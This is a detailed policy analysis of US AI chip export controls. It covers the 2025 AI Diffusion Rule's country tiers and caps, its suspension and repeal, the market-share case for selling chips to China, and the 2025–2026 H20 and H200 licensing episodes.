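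This gave Washington something to bargain with. The Emirati technology company G42 wanted Nvidia chips but had Chinese investments and Huawei equipment. After months of negotiation, it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed the Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and the United States approved some of the licences. Microsoft and the Biden administration saw the deal as a success. But most people involved found the process frustrating, and officials could not repeat it for every country that wanted a large data centre.

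In October 2024 BIS tried to speed up exports by letting data centres in countries where chip exports required a licence apply for approval as trusted operators. Approved data centres could then receive chips without a separate licence for each order. By then smugglers had moved to countries that the 2023 revision did not cover, especially in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) names Malaysia and Thailand as hotspots and compares the pursuit of smugglers to "whack-a-mole", because each new control moves the smuggling to another country.

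### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. Despite its name, the rule was meant to limit and direct the spread of AI technology. It also introduced a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced American models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

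The worldwide requirement was partly meant to stop smuggling, since it would have let officials see who was buying large numbers of chips and refuse suspicious orders. It also addressed a new concern, the build-up of very large numbers of chips in any foreign country. BIS wanted the clusters capable of training the most powerful models to stay in the United States or in countries where theft and misuse were unlikely. The earlier rules had rested on a judgement that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of China's military.

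The rule sorted countries into three groups. The first consisted of 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips for domestic use without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control. Once a buyer's orders reached a TPP of 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s, the certificate also had to go to BIS.

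China, the other Group D:5 countries and Macau formed the group with the least access. The rule changed nothing for them, and officials still refused licences by default.

The middle group contained all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf states. Buyers there could obtain chips in several ways.

Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26,900,000 a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if they came directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. BIS considered this well below the number needed to train the most advanced models. But DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was only a fifth larger, and a buyer could have used the exemption again the following January. Carnegie also pointed out that a company could set up several shell organisations and order 1,700 chips through each. It proposed reducing the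 exemption to about 300 H100s.

For larger orders, a buyer could apply for an ordinary licence. Officials would normally approve applications until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached a TPP of 790,000,000, equal to about 49,900 H100s, and refuse them after that. A government could have the limit doubled by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, newer chips would have used it up faster. It would have covered fewer than 22,000 B200s.

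The last two routes were for approved operators, whose chips did not count towards the country's cap. A "national" operator could be based anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, and it received a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. The allowance rose from 633,000,000 (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each operator's cluster about a year, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

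Several government departments reviewed each company that applied to become a national operator. The company had to disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces in D:5 countries and meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists FedRAMP High among these standards. It is the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

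A "universal" operator had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries. With a single approval, it could build data centres almost anywhere outside the D:5 group and Macau, as long as it gave 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. The scheme mainly suited American cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. An operator could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and the 18 favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 at home, and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India.

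| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country to the end of 2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | 1.58 billion per country to the end of 2027 | 99,800 |
| National operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 to 320,000 |
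| Universal operator | 7 percent of the operator's computing power per country | Depends on the operator |

### A large data centre in Poland

Suppose a Polish company had wanted to build a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 15,832 each, they have an aggregate TPP of 1,583,200,000.

Through small orders, the company could have bought only about 1,700 chips a year, or 5,100 by the end of 2027. Ordinary licences would have covered about half the project, and only if no other Polish company needed one. If the Polish government had reached an agreement with Washington, the cap would have doubled. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the doubled cap with roughly 100,000 high-end chips, but for the H100 the exact number is 99,797. The company would have used up the entire national allowance until 2028 and still been 203 chips short.

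The company's best choice was to become a national operator. Hughes Hubbard & Reed, another law firm, thought perhaps the most important feature of this scheme was that its chip allowance was separate from the country cap. The allowance would have been 45 chips too small for the whole project at the end of 2025, but would have risen to about 120,000 H100s in January 2026. The company could therefore have opened the site in stages and completed it within a year of the rule's publication. In return, it would have had to accept American security standards and scrutiny of its Chinese connections.

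Poland could also have invited an American cloud company to build the site. Under the 7 percent limit, the company would have needed to own the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide. A company with half a million could have installed only 35,000 in Poland. The American company would also have owned the chips, which matters to a government that wants its own computing power.

A project of 400,000 H100s would have been too large for any single national operator, even in 2027. Several approved operators could have built separate sites in Poland, but BIS did not intend any of them to have a frontier cluster. The rule therefore left a middle-group country plenty of computing power for business and research but made it very difficult to train the world's most powerful models there.

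### Three strategies in one rule

The rule combined caps, exemptions and approvals in an attempt to satisfy people who wanted different things. A month before it appeared, Winter-Levy had divided them into supporters of control, diffusion and leverage.

Those who favour control mostly expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. They worry about large data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where people with physical access could steal a model's parameters or the government could seize the site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also fear that if more countries can train frontier models, they will race each other and have less time for safety testing.

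Supporters of diffusion include many technology companies, along with analysts who expect slower AI progress. They think customers who build on one country's cloud services will find it expensive to switch later, so the United States should reach them before China does. They also warn that export controls can create competitors, and point to American restrictions on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. They think China may become competitive in running models before training them, since running them often requires fewer cutting-edge chips.

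The G42 deal is an example of leverage. Supporters of leverage include both diplomats who want influence over countries with ties to China and advocates of international AI safety standards.

The rule gave each group something it wanted. The caps and the requirement that American operators keep half their computing power in the United States gave the country control over the largest clusters. Small orders and sales to the 18 favoured countries could continue almost freely, and BIS did not newly restrict foreigners' use of American models over the internet. The doubled cap and the operator schemes let those who accepted American conditions get more chips.

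These aims also conflicted. A cap gives Washington leverage only over countries that expect to reach it, and most had no plans for anything close to 50,000 H100s. The few that did, such as India and the Gulf states, were also the customers whom supporters of diffusion least wanted to lose. The rule also limited what governments could gain by bargaining, since they could earn a doubled cap but had no described way to move from the middle group to the favoured one. Carnegie suggested telling governments openly that promotion was possible, which would have strengthened the American offer and made the system look less like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries.

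### Objections and replies

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle, which rents out computing power, called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that countries in the middle group would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent if buying American chips meant paperwork, caps and inspections.

Biden officials had considered this risk for a year and argued that China had nothing to sell. In January 2025, according to Carnegie, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips. China was still importing, stockpiling and smuggling foreign chips because it could not make enough for itself. Buyers who disliked the American conditions would therefore have had no other source of comparable chips in large quantities.

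This was a good answer for 2025, but it depended on China's chip shortage lasting. The caps ran to the end of 2027, and companies plan data centres years ahead. A government that resented its place in the middle group could accept American terms and still prepare to buy Chinese chips later. Carnegie also expected the American advantage to shrink as China learned to produce advanced chips at scale.

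Foreign governments objected mainly to the ranking. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. The ranking also split existing alliances, placing 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 in the middle group. Few of these countries had plans that came near the cap, so the practical effect on most of them would have been small, but the ranking implied that Washington trusted some close allies less than others.

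The uniform cap was harder to defend. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that every country got the same allocation. The 49,900 H100s would have provided one chip for every 29,000 people in India, and one for every 11 or 12 in Malta. A uniform figure spared BIS from negotiating with some 150 governments, but it did not reflect a country's size or importance to the United States. Carnegie wanted India to have a higher cap, and Israel, Switzerland and the entire EU to have favoured status.

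Carnegie also thought the 7 percent limit on universal operators did little for security, because these operators already had to follow strict standards and keep at least three quarters of their computing power in the United States and the favoured countries. Carnegie would have let companies decide how to divide the rest. It still supported the basic structure and warned that any replacement would face the same problems.

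The rule had defenders in both parties. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, praised the approach in the Wall Street Journal. The new Trump administration nevertheless turned against the rule.

### What changed in May 2025, and what did not

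On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it argued mainly that the requirements would have held back American innovation with burdensome regulation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised an "inclusive" strategy of sharing American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The bureau also promised a replacement rule.

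The decision suspended the worldwide licence requirement, the caps for the middle group and the new control on models. A Polish or Indian company could again buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as it had no Chinese parent company and did not plan a forbidden use.

BIS was still trying to restrict China while loosening the rules for most other countries. Officials still refused licences for advanced chips by default, and the H20 had needed a licence since April. The controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory remained in force, as did the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters. On the same day, BIS published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and ways to detect diversion.

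This left the old problem of third countries unsolved. Five days before the announcement, Carnegie had described repeal without a replacement as a reasonable short-term choice, but predicted that smuggling through Southeast Asia would continue. It was also sceptical of replacing the rule with separate deals for each country. The G42 agreement had taken months for a single company, and the State and Commerce Departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of deals at once. Requiring licences everywhere during the talks might halt exports by accident.

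### A rule in force that nobody enforced

BIS could not repeal the regulation by press release and did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months. Until then, exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still mattered.

The licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters caused particular confusion. It dated from 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to another paragraph of the export regulations. When BIS said it would not enforce the 2025 rule, exporters could easily conclude that the moved requirement was suspended too. BIS did not state until 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that the requirement had applied all along. The bureau encouraged companies to report their own violations, as Greenberg Traurig noted, but allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had until further notice. Otherwise, some operators would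 have had to shut down equipment because of a sale they had believed to be legal.

The replacement took even longer. An official summary from 2025 described the plan as repealing parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a simpler system for exports. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Both articles appeared on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulation.

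Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine the original announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. Commerce argued that it had only begun to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and was using its normal discretion over enforcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) agreed that the repeal had only begun but rejected the argument about enforcement. It concluded that an instruction never to enforce a regulation against anyone was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had already been repealed.

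The decision did not require BIS to enforce the rule, and a company that had relied on the government's announcement would have had a strong defence. But the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. It could bring one over a June 2025 shipment until June 2030, during the next presidential term.

BIS finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept an exemption for companies that manufacture AI chips and restored the licence requirements for the countries it had added in 2023.

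## The argument that selling chips slows China's chipmakers

While the Trump administration was dismantling the AI Diffusion Rule, several officials argued that the United States should also sell some chips to China. Jake Sullivan had accepted lost sales in exchange for a larger lead. The officials who made the market-share argument thought lost sales would eventually shrink the lead, because the money would go to Huawei.

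### The case for selling

David Sacks gave the fullest version of this argument in an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt (2025), *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*. Sacks, who was White House AI adviser until March 2026, according to Reuters, called the H200 a "lagging" chip that the United States could safely sell. He argued that each sale would take market share from Huawei, and with it the revenue Huawei needs to expand. It would also keep China's AI developers, several hundred thousand by his count, on Nvidia's software. If Huawei had the world's second-largest chip market to itself, Sacks expected it to grow until it could export cheap chips everywhere.

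Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts more emphasis on developers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he described a loop in which having more chips in use attracts more developers, who write programs that make the chips more useful and increase sales. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He accepted that China could build its own chips, so he said the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build", as Quartz quoted him. The chip then on offer was the H20, which he ranked as Nvidia's fourth best.

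Lutnick's formula ties the American limit to Chinese progress, and by that standard the H200 was a generous offer. Chris McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Huawei planned no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027, which put the H200 about two years ahead of what China could build.

These statements combine four claims: sales in China fund American research, sales lost to Huawei would fund its research, higher production would make Huawei's chips cheaper and better, and developers who stay with Nvidia do not help build Huawei's software. Any of these could be true without the others.

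### Revenue for Nvidia and for Huawei

Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. Huang told Stratechery that the H20 restrictions of April 2025 had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and $5.5 billion in written-off inventory.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that rate, a full year's sales would have been less than a fifth of Huang's $50 billion.

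In August 2025 Trump agreed to speed up H20 licences in return for the US government receiving 15 percent of the sales revenue, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*. On $15 billion of sales, that would be $2.25 billion. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that this is inconsistent, because if revenue helps chip companies develop faster, taking some of it from Nvidia slows American chip development.

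Nvidia also gains nothing extra from a Chinese order if it could have sold the same chips elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues that until Nvidia can meet all its demand, every chip sold to China is one not sold in America. This is true if both orders need the same factory time and memory. It is less clearly true of an older chip like the H200, which some American buyers may no longer want.

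The White House gives more weight to the effect on Huawei. Sriram Krishnan, another of its AI advisers, argued that exports reduce the revenue of companies like Huawei and so slow their technical growth, according to Axios. But exports reduce Huawei's revenue only if they replace orders that Huawei could have filled.

### The experience curve

Chip factories get better with practice. Engineers find and fix the steps that ruin chips, which raises the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer costs $12,000 to process and has room for 60 chips. Each working chip costs $600 if 20 of them work, but $300 if 40 do.

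The experience curve is a simple model of this kind of learning. It assumes that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number of chips ever made doubles:

unit cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the fall in cost per doubling and n is the number of doublings. The following example uses invented figures of a 20 percent fall per doubling and a $10,000 starting cost.

| Total chips ever made | Doublings | Unit cost |
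|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 | $8,000 |
| 400,000 | 2 | $6,400 |
| 800,000 | 3 | $5,120 |
| 1,600,000 | 4 | $4,096 |

Suppose a Chinese company has made 400,000 chips and would make another 1.2 million if it had no American competition at home. Its unit cost would fall to $4,096. If American companies took 800,000 of those orders, it would make only 400,000 more, and its unit cost would fall only to $5,120. That is 25 percent higher, which would handicap the company in export markets.

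But American companies had to take two thirds of the new orders to achieve this, and the Chinese company's costs still fell. In this model, selling chips delays a rival's progress but does not stop it. Practice also helps most with the manufacturing process a factory already uses, and it cannot replace a lithography machine the factory cannot buy.

### CUDA and the developers

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, lets a programmer split a calculation into thousands of pieces that the chip works on at once. Nvidia also supplies debugging tools and libraries of finished routines for tasks such as multiplying tables of numbers or moving data between chips. Most AI researchers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for them, so they rarely write CUDA code themselves.

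Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A team that switches to it may have to rewrite its custom routines, adjust its model to different memory and connections, and track down errors that few people have seen before. Huawei can then fix the errors and other teams can reuse the code, which makes the next switch easier. Sacks and Huang want to prevent Chinese developers from doing this work for Huawei.

How much this matters depends partly on how many developers China has. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that half of the world's AI developers are in China. At other times he has said that half of AI researchers are Chinese, which is a different claim because, as he points out, many of them work for American companies. Chip sales to China mainly affect developers who live there.

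Patel doubted that CUDA keeps customers with Nvidia for long. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built strong competitors. Huang replied that switching chips takes a lot of work and that a computing platform is much harder to replace than a car. He cited x86 and Arm, two processor designs whose users have stayed with them for decades. Patel is probably right about leading AI companies, which can pay engineers to convert their software if the savings are large enough, and Huang about small companies, which will usually take whatever works immediately.

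Chinese developers were slow to leave Nvidia. Of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024, 100 had been trained on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). This shows that Nvidia had a strong position to protect and that two years of controls had not driven developers to Huawei, though Nvidia could still sell them weaker chips during that time.

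### Demand or factory capacity

Whether American sales reduce Huawei's production depends on what limits that production. A chipmaker cannot sell more chips than customers want or more than its factories can make, so its output is the smaller of the two. If Chinese customers prefer American chips when they can get them, then:

Chinese output = the smaller of (total demand − American sales) and factory capacity

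The table works through two cases with invented numbers, in millions of chips of equal computing power.

| Case | Total demand | Factory capacity | American sales | Chinese output | China's total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is the limit | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Demand is the limit | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Factories are the limit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Factories are the limit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

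When demand limits how many chips Chinese companies make, the market-share argument works as Sacks describes it. If American companies sell 400,000 chips in China, Chinese companies make 400,000 fewer, and China has no more computing power than before. The Chinese companies lose revenue and production experience.

When factory capacity is the limit, the same sales do not reduce Chinese output. The factories still run at full capacity and gain just as much experience, and China gets 400,000 more chips. In this example, American companies would have to sell 2 million chips before Chinese factories lost any orders, and by then China would have three times as much computing power as it could have produced alone.

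Large sales might even help Huawei abroad. Sacks expects Huawei to export at low prices if the United States leaves it the Chinese market. But McGuire argues that while chips are scarce, American chips could meet enough of China's own demand to free Chinese chips for data centres in other countries.

Huang and his critics therefore disagree largely about the state of Chinese factories. Huang told Patel that China has "plenty of chips", too much manufacturing capacity and empty, fully powered data centres. With so much energy, he said, it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If so, demand limits how many chips China makes, and Huang has a good case for selling. But some of his evidence concerns mainstream chips, such as those in cars and household appliances, and a factory that makes those cannot simply switch to making advanced AI processors.

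Patel asked why China would want Nvidia's chips if it already had enough. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are better and easier to program, and that customers settle for what they have when there is no better choice. His answer reasonably explains why a customer might prefer Nvidia, but not why Chinese AI companies keep complaining of a shortage of computing power.

McGuire thinks Huawei lacks advanced tools and memory, not customers. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far below that number, so the boost to China was much smaller than he feared, and any pressure on Huawei was also small.

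An essay in AI Frontiers also argues that Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand. It draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has studied whether to sell Blackwell and Hopper chips to China. The essay adds that Chinese developers will use American chips to build models that compete with American ones, so sales that benefit Nvidia can hurt other American companies.

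### Would Beijing support its chipmakers anyway?

Even if Huawei's growth were limited by demand, American chip sales would slow it only if the Chinese government let them. The government could subsidise Chinese chipmakers, reserve public contracts for them or tell companies not to buy from Nvidia.

Huang believes the controls created much of this support. He said in AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) that they gave local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the very best, to weaken its economic incentive to speed up its own chip development.

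China set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, which counts against the strong version of this claim. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, also describe China spending enormous sums on substitutes, which they see as a sign that the controls hurt. Renewed sales would probably not persuade Beijing to stop this spending, since Washington could withdraw them again, as it did with the H20.

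The controls could still have changed how private companies behaved, and here Huang and Brookings have a stronger point than they do about subsidies. A government that pays for a chip factory cannot easily replace a demanding customer who runs the chips every day and reports what goes wrong. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to be that customer for Huawei because they could buy from Nvidia.

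Sacks acknowledged in December 2025 that Beijing seemed to be keeping Nvidia's chips out to support Huawei. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Both explanations weaken the market-share argument. If Beijing is protecting Huawei, American companies cannot win enough orders to slow Huawei down. If Beijing is bargaining for better chips, it expects to gain more from their computing power than Huawei would lose.

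Beijing also has the most reason to allow American chips into China while the country's own factories can't meet demand. American companies will therefore find it easiest to sell there when their sales do Huawei the least harm.

### What sales can do during a shortage

Those who favour selling can still argue that revenue and developers' software habits matter even while factory capacity limits how many chips China can make. Suppose a shortage lets Huawei sell a million chips at $20,000 each, and competition from Nvidia then forces the price down to $16,000 (these numbers are also invented). Huawei's output stays the same, but its revenue falls from $20 billion to $16 billion, leaving less for research. However, a few American chips would not lower the price much in a severe shortage, and the Chinese government could replace the lost revenue.

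The argument about software is harder to dismiss. If Huawei sells every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia won't much change how many users it has, but it may change who they are. With H200s available, the strongest Chinese AI companies could stay on CUDA and leave Huawei's chips to state companies and less demanding customers. Huawei would then lose the help of the engineers most able to improve its software. Huang worries particularly about DeepSeek, and told Patel it would be a "horrible outcome" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first.

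The shortage may also end. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but predicts that they will at best slow the development of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. If Chinese factories catch up in a few years, developers who have used CUDA throughout may be reluctant to switch. Selling chips now would then help protect Nvidia's later position, but it would give China more computing power in the meantime. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive, as Patel suggested they might be, will think that the added computing power matters more than Nvidia's later position.

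Renting out chips might keep foreign developers writing for CUDA with less risk than selling the chips. AI Frontiers cites a proposal by Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Lennart Heim to give foreign customers cloud access to chips in the United States or allied countries. American companies would still earn money, and the provider could check its customers and cut them off. Whether to include Chinese companies is a separate question, and the November 2026 rule now restricts large rentals to them.

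### Evidence that would settle it

Nvidia's market share is weak evidence of which case applies. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that the company's share in China had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50, and took this as proof that the controls had failed. But its share could fall that far without local companies making any more chips. If Nvidia sold 1.9 million chips in China and local companies sold 100,000, cutting Nvidia's sales to 100,000 would lower its share from 95 percent to 50. Huawei's record year, which Huang also cites, is only slightly better evidence, because revenue can rise with prices as well as output.

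Unsold Huawei chips or idle production lines would suggest that demand limits Huawei's sales, while waiting lists and high resale prices would suggest that factory capacity does. McGuire cites DeepSeek's repeated statements that computing power is its main constraint. These are consistent with a shortage but not conclusive, since a company may be short of good chips while poor ones sit unsold.

Nvidia's halt to licensed shipments in November 2026 offers a more direct test. If its sales had been holding back Chinese chip production, output should rise above its previous path as customers turn to Huawei. If factory capacity was the limit, output should stay on that path while prices rise or data centres cannot get enough chips. Analysts would have to allow for stockpiles, smuggling and factories already under construction, any of which could hide the effect of losing $2.4 billion a quarter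 in Nvidia sales.

The claim about software needs different evidence. Researchers could compare Chinese companies that received H200s with similar ones that did not, and count how many engineers each kept working on Huawei's platform. If the companies with H200s cut back that work, Sacks and Huang would be right that access to American chips keeps developers in the habit of using American software, even when chips are scarce. If those companies continued the work in case Washington banned sales again, the sales would have benefited the United States much less.

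## What happened when the US licensed chip sales to China

The US government has twice let Nvidia sell China an AI chip it had previously blocked, the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026. Each time, the Chinese government limited purchases, and Nvidia sold far fewer chips than American officials were willing to license. The sales are therefore weak evidence about whether American competition slows Huawei, but clearer evidence about whether the Chinese government would allow that competition.

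### The H20, banned and then unwanted

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, said three months later that it would grant licences, and in August settled on a 15 percent share of the revenue. Wccftech's *NVIDIA H20 AI export license approval reportedly faces a backlog*, drawing on Reuters, reports that BIS had yet to approve a single licence after the administration lifted the ban. The bureau had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and its backlog of applications was the largest in about thirty years.

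By the time the US issued the first licences, Beijing had turned against the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over claims that someone could track or disable the chip remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a "back door", but officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the US government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

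Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei, or it may have been holding out for a better chip, as Chris McGuire suspected. If it was holding out, the tactic worked when Trump said on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

### A tariff in place of a revenue share

Trump's offer covered "approved customers" and came with a 25 percent cut for the US government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect the money. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that BIS released a new licensing rule on 13 January and that Trump imposed a 25 percent chip tariff by proclamation the next day.

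A tariff applies to goods entering the United States, and H200s made in Taiwan would not normally pass through the country on their way to Shanghai. The BIS rule made the tariff possible by easing licensing only for chips that were tested in an American laboratory and then exported from the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia therefore routed the chips through the United States, where the government collected the 25 percent tariff.

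### The conditions in the January rule

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits easily, but AMD's competing chip, the MI325X, only just meets them. Its dense 8-bit speed of about 2,615 trillion operations a second gives it a TPP of 20,919, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second.

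The exporter also had to limit the total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau to at most half the total TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers, so at least two chips had to go to US customers for every one sent to China or Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) describes this as ensuring that at least half of the supply serves the US market, but the US share could be lower because the rule did not limit sales to other countries.

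The cap is based on all American sales since the chip's launch. If a company had shipped 2 million units of an older chip to American customers over two years, it could send 1 million to China in a single year, even if Americans had stopped buying that chip. The cap therefore allows the most exports for popular chips near the end of their life, such as the H200.

A separate condition protected American buyers from shortages. The exporter had to certify, with supporting data, that its Chinese sales would not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, and show that they would not take factory capacity away from equally advanced or better chips for American users. The condition addresses the objection that each chip sold to China is one that an American cannot buy. Strict enforcement could have stopped most new H200 production for China, because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's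 newer Blackwell chips on closely related production lines. Nvidia would have had to rely on stock or spare capacity.

The testing laboratory had to be based in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it could test a sample from each shipment and had to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. This check would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip than the licence allowed, but it would not show what happened to the chips in China.

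BIS relied mainly on written statements from exporters to prevent misuse of the chips. Exporters had to confirm that the chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer would screen remote users. With the application, they also had to submit a list of any remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. BIS promised to check these statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials can inspect a Chinese data centre only with Beijing's cooperation.

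Cloud companies that bought the chips also needed BIS's approval to transfer the weights of a model trained on them to anyone the licence did not name. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes models that anyone can download. Read literally, the condition would prevent it from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS could easily spot a public release, but it would find it much harder to prove which chips were used to train the model.

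ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warned exporters about the cost of gathering all this information just to apply, but it deterred few of them.

### 879,868 chips on paper

Export licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets a congressional committee publish them if it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, did so on 19 November 2026. Its announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

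Companies had asked to sell China 3,444,160 chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers and gives the status of every approval on 11 May as "Approved, not shipped".

The Washington Post counted almost 580,000 Nvidia chips among the approvals, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves about 300,000 from AMD, which matches four AMD approvals of 75,000 each. The table converts the chips to H100 equivalents by TPP, assuming all the Nvidia chips were H200s and all the AMD chips were MI325Xs. An H200 counts as one H100 and an MI325X as 1.32.

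| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 174,100 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 174,100 |
| DiDi | 0 | 75,000 | 99,100 |
| Kuaishou | 0 | 75,000 | 99,100 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Others | about 307,900 | 0 | 307,900 |
| Total | about 579,900 | 300,000 | about 976,300 |

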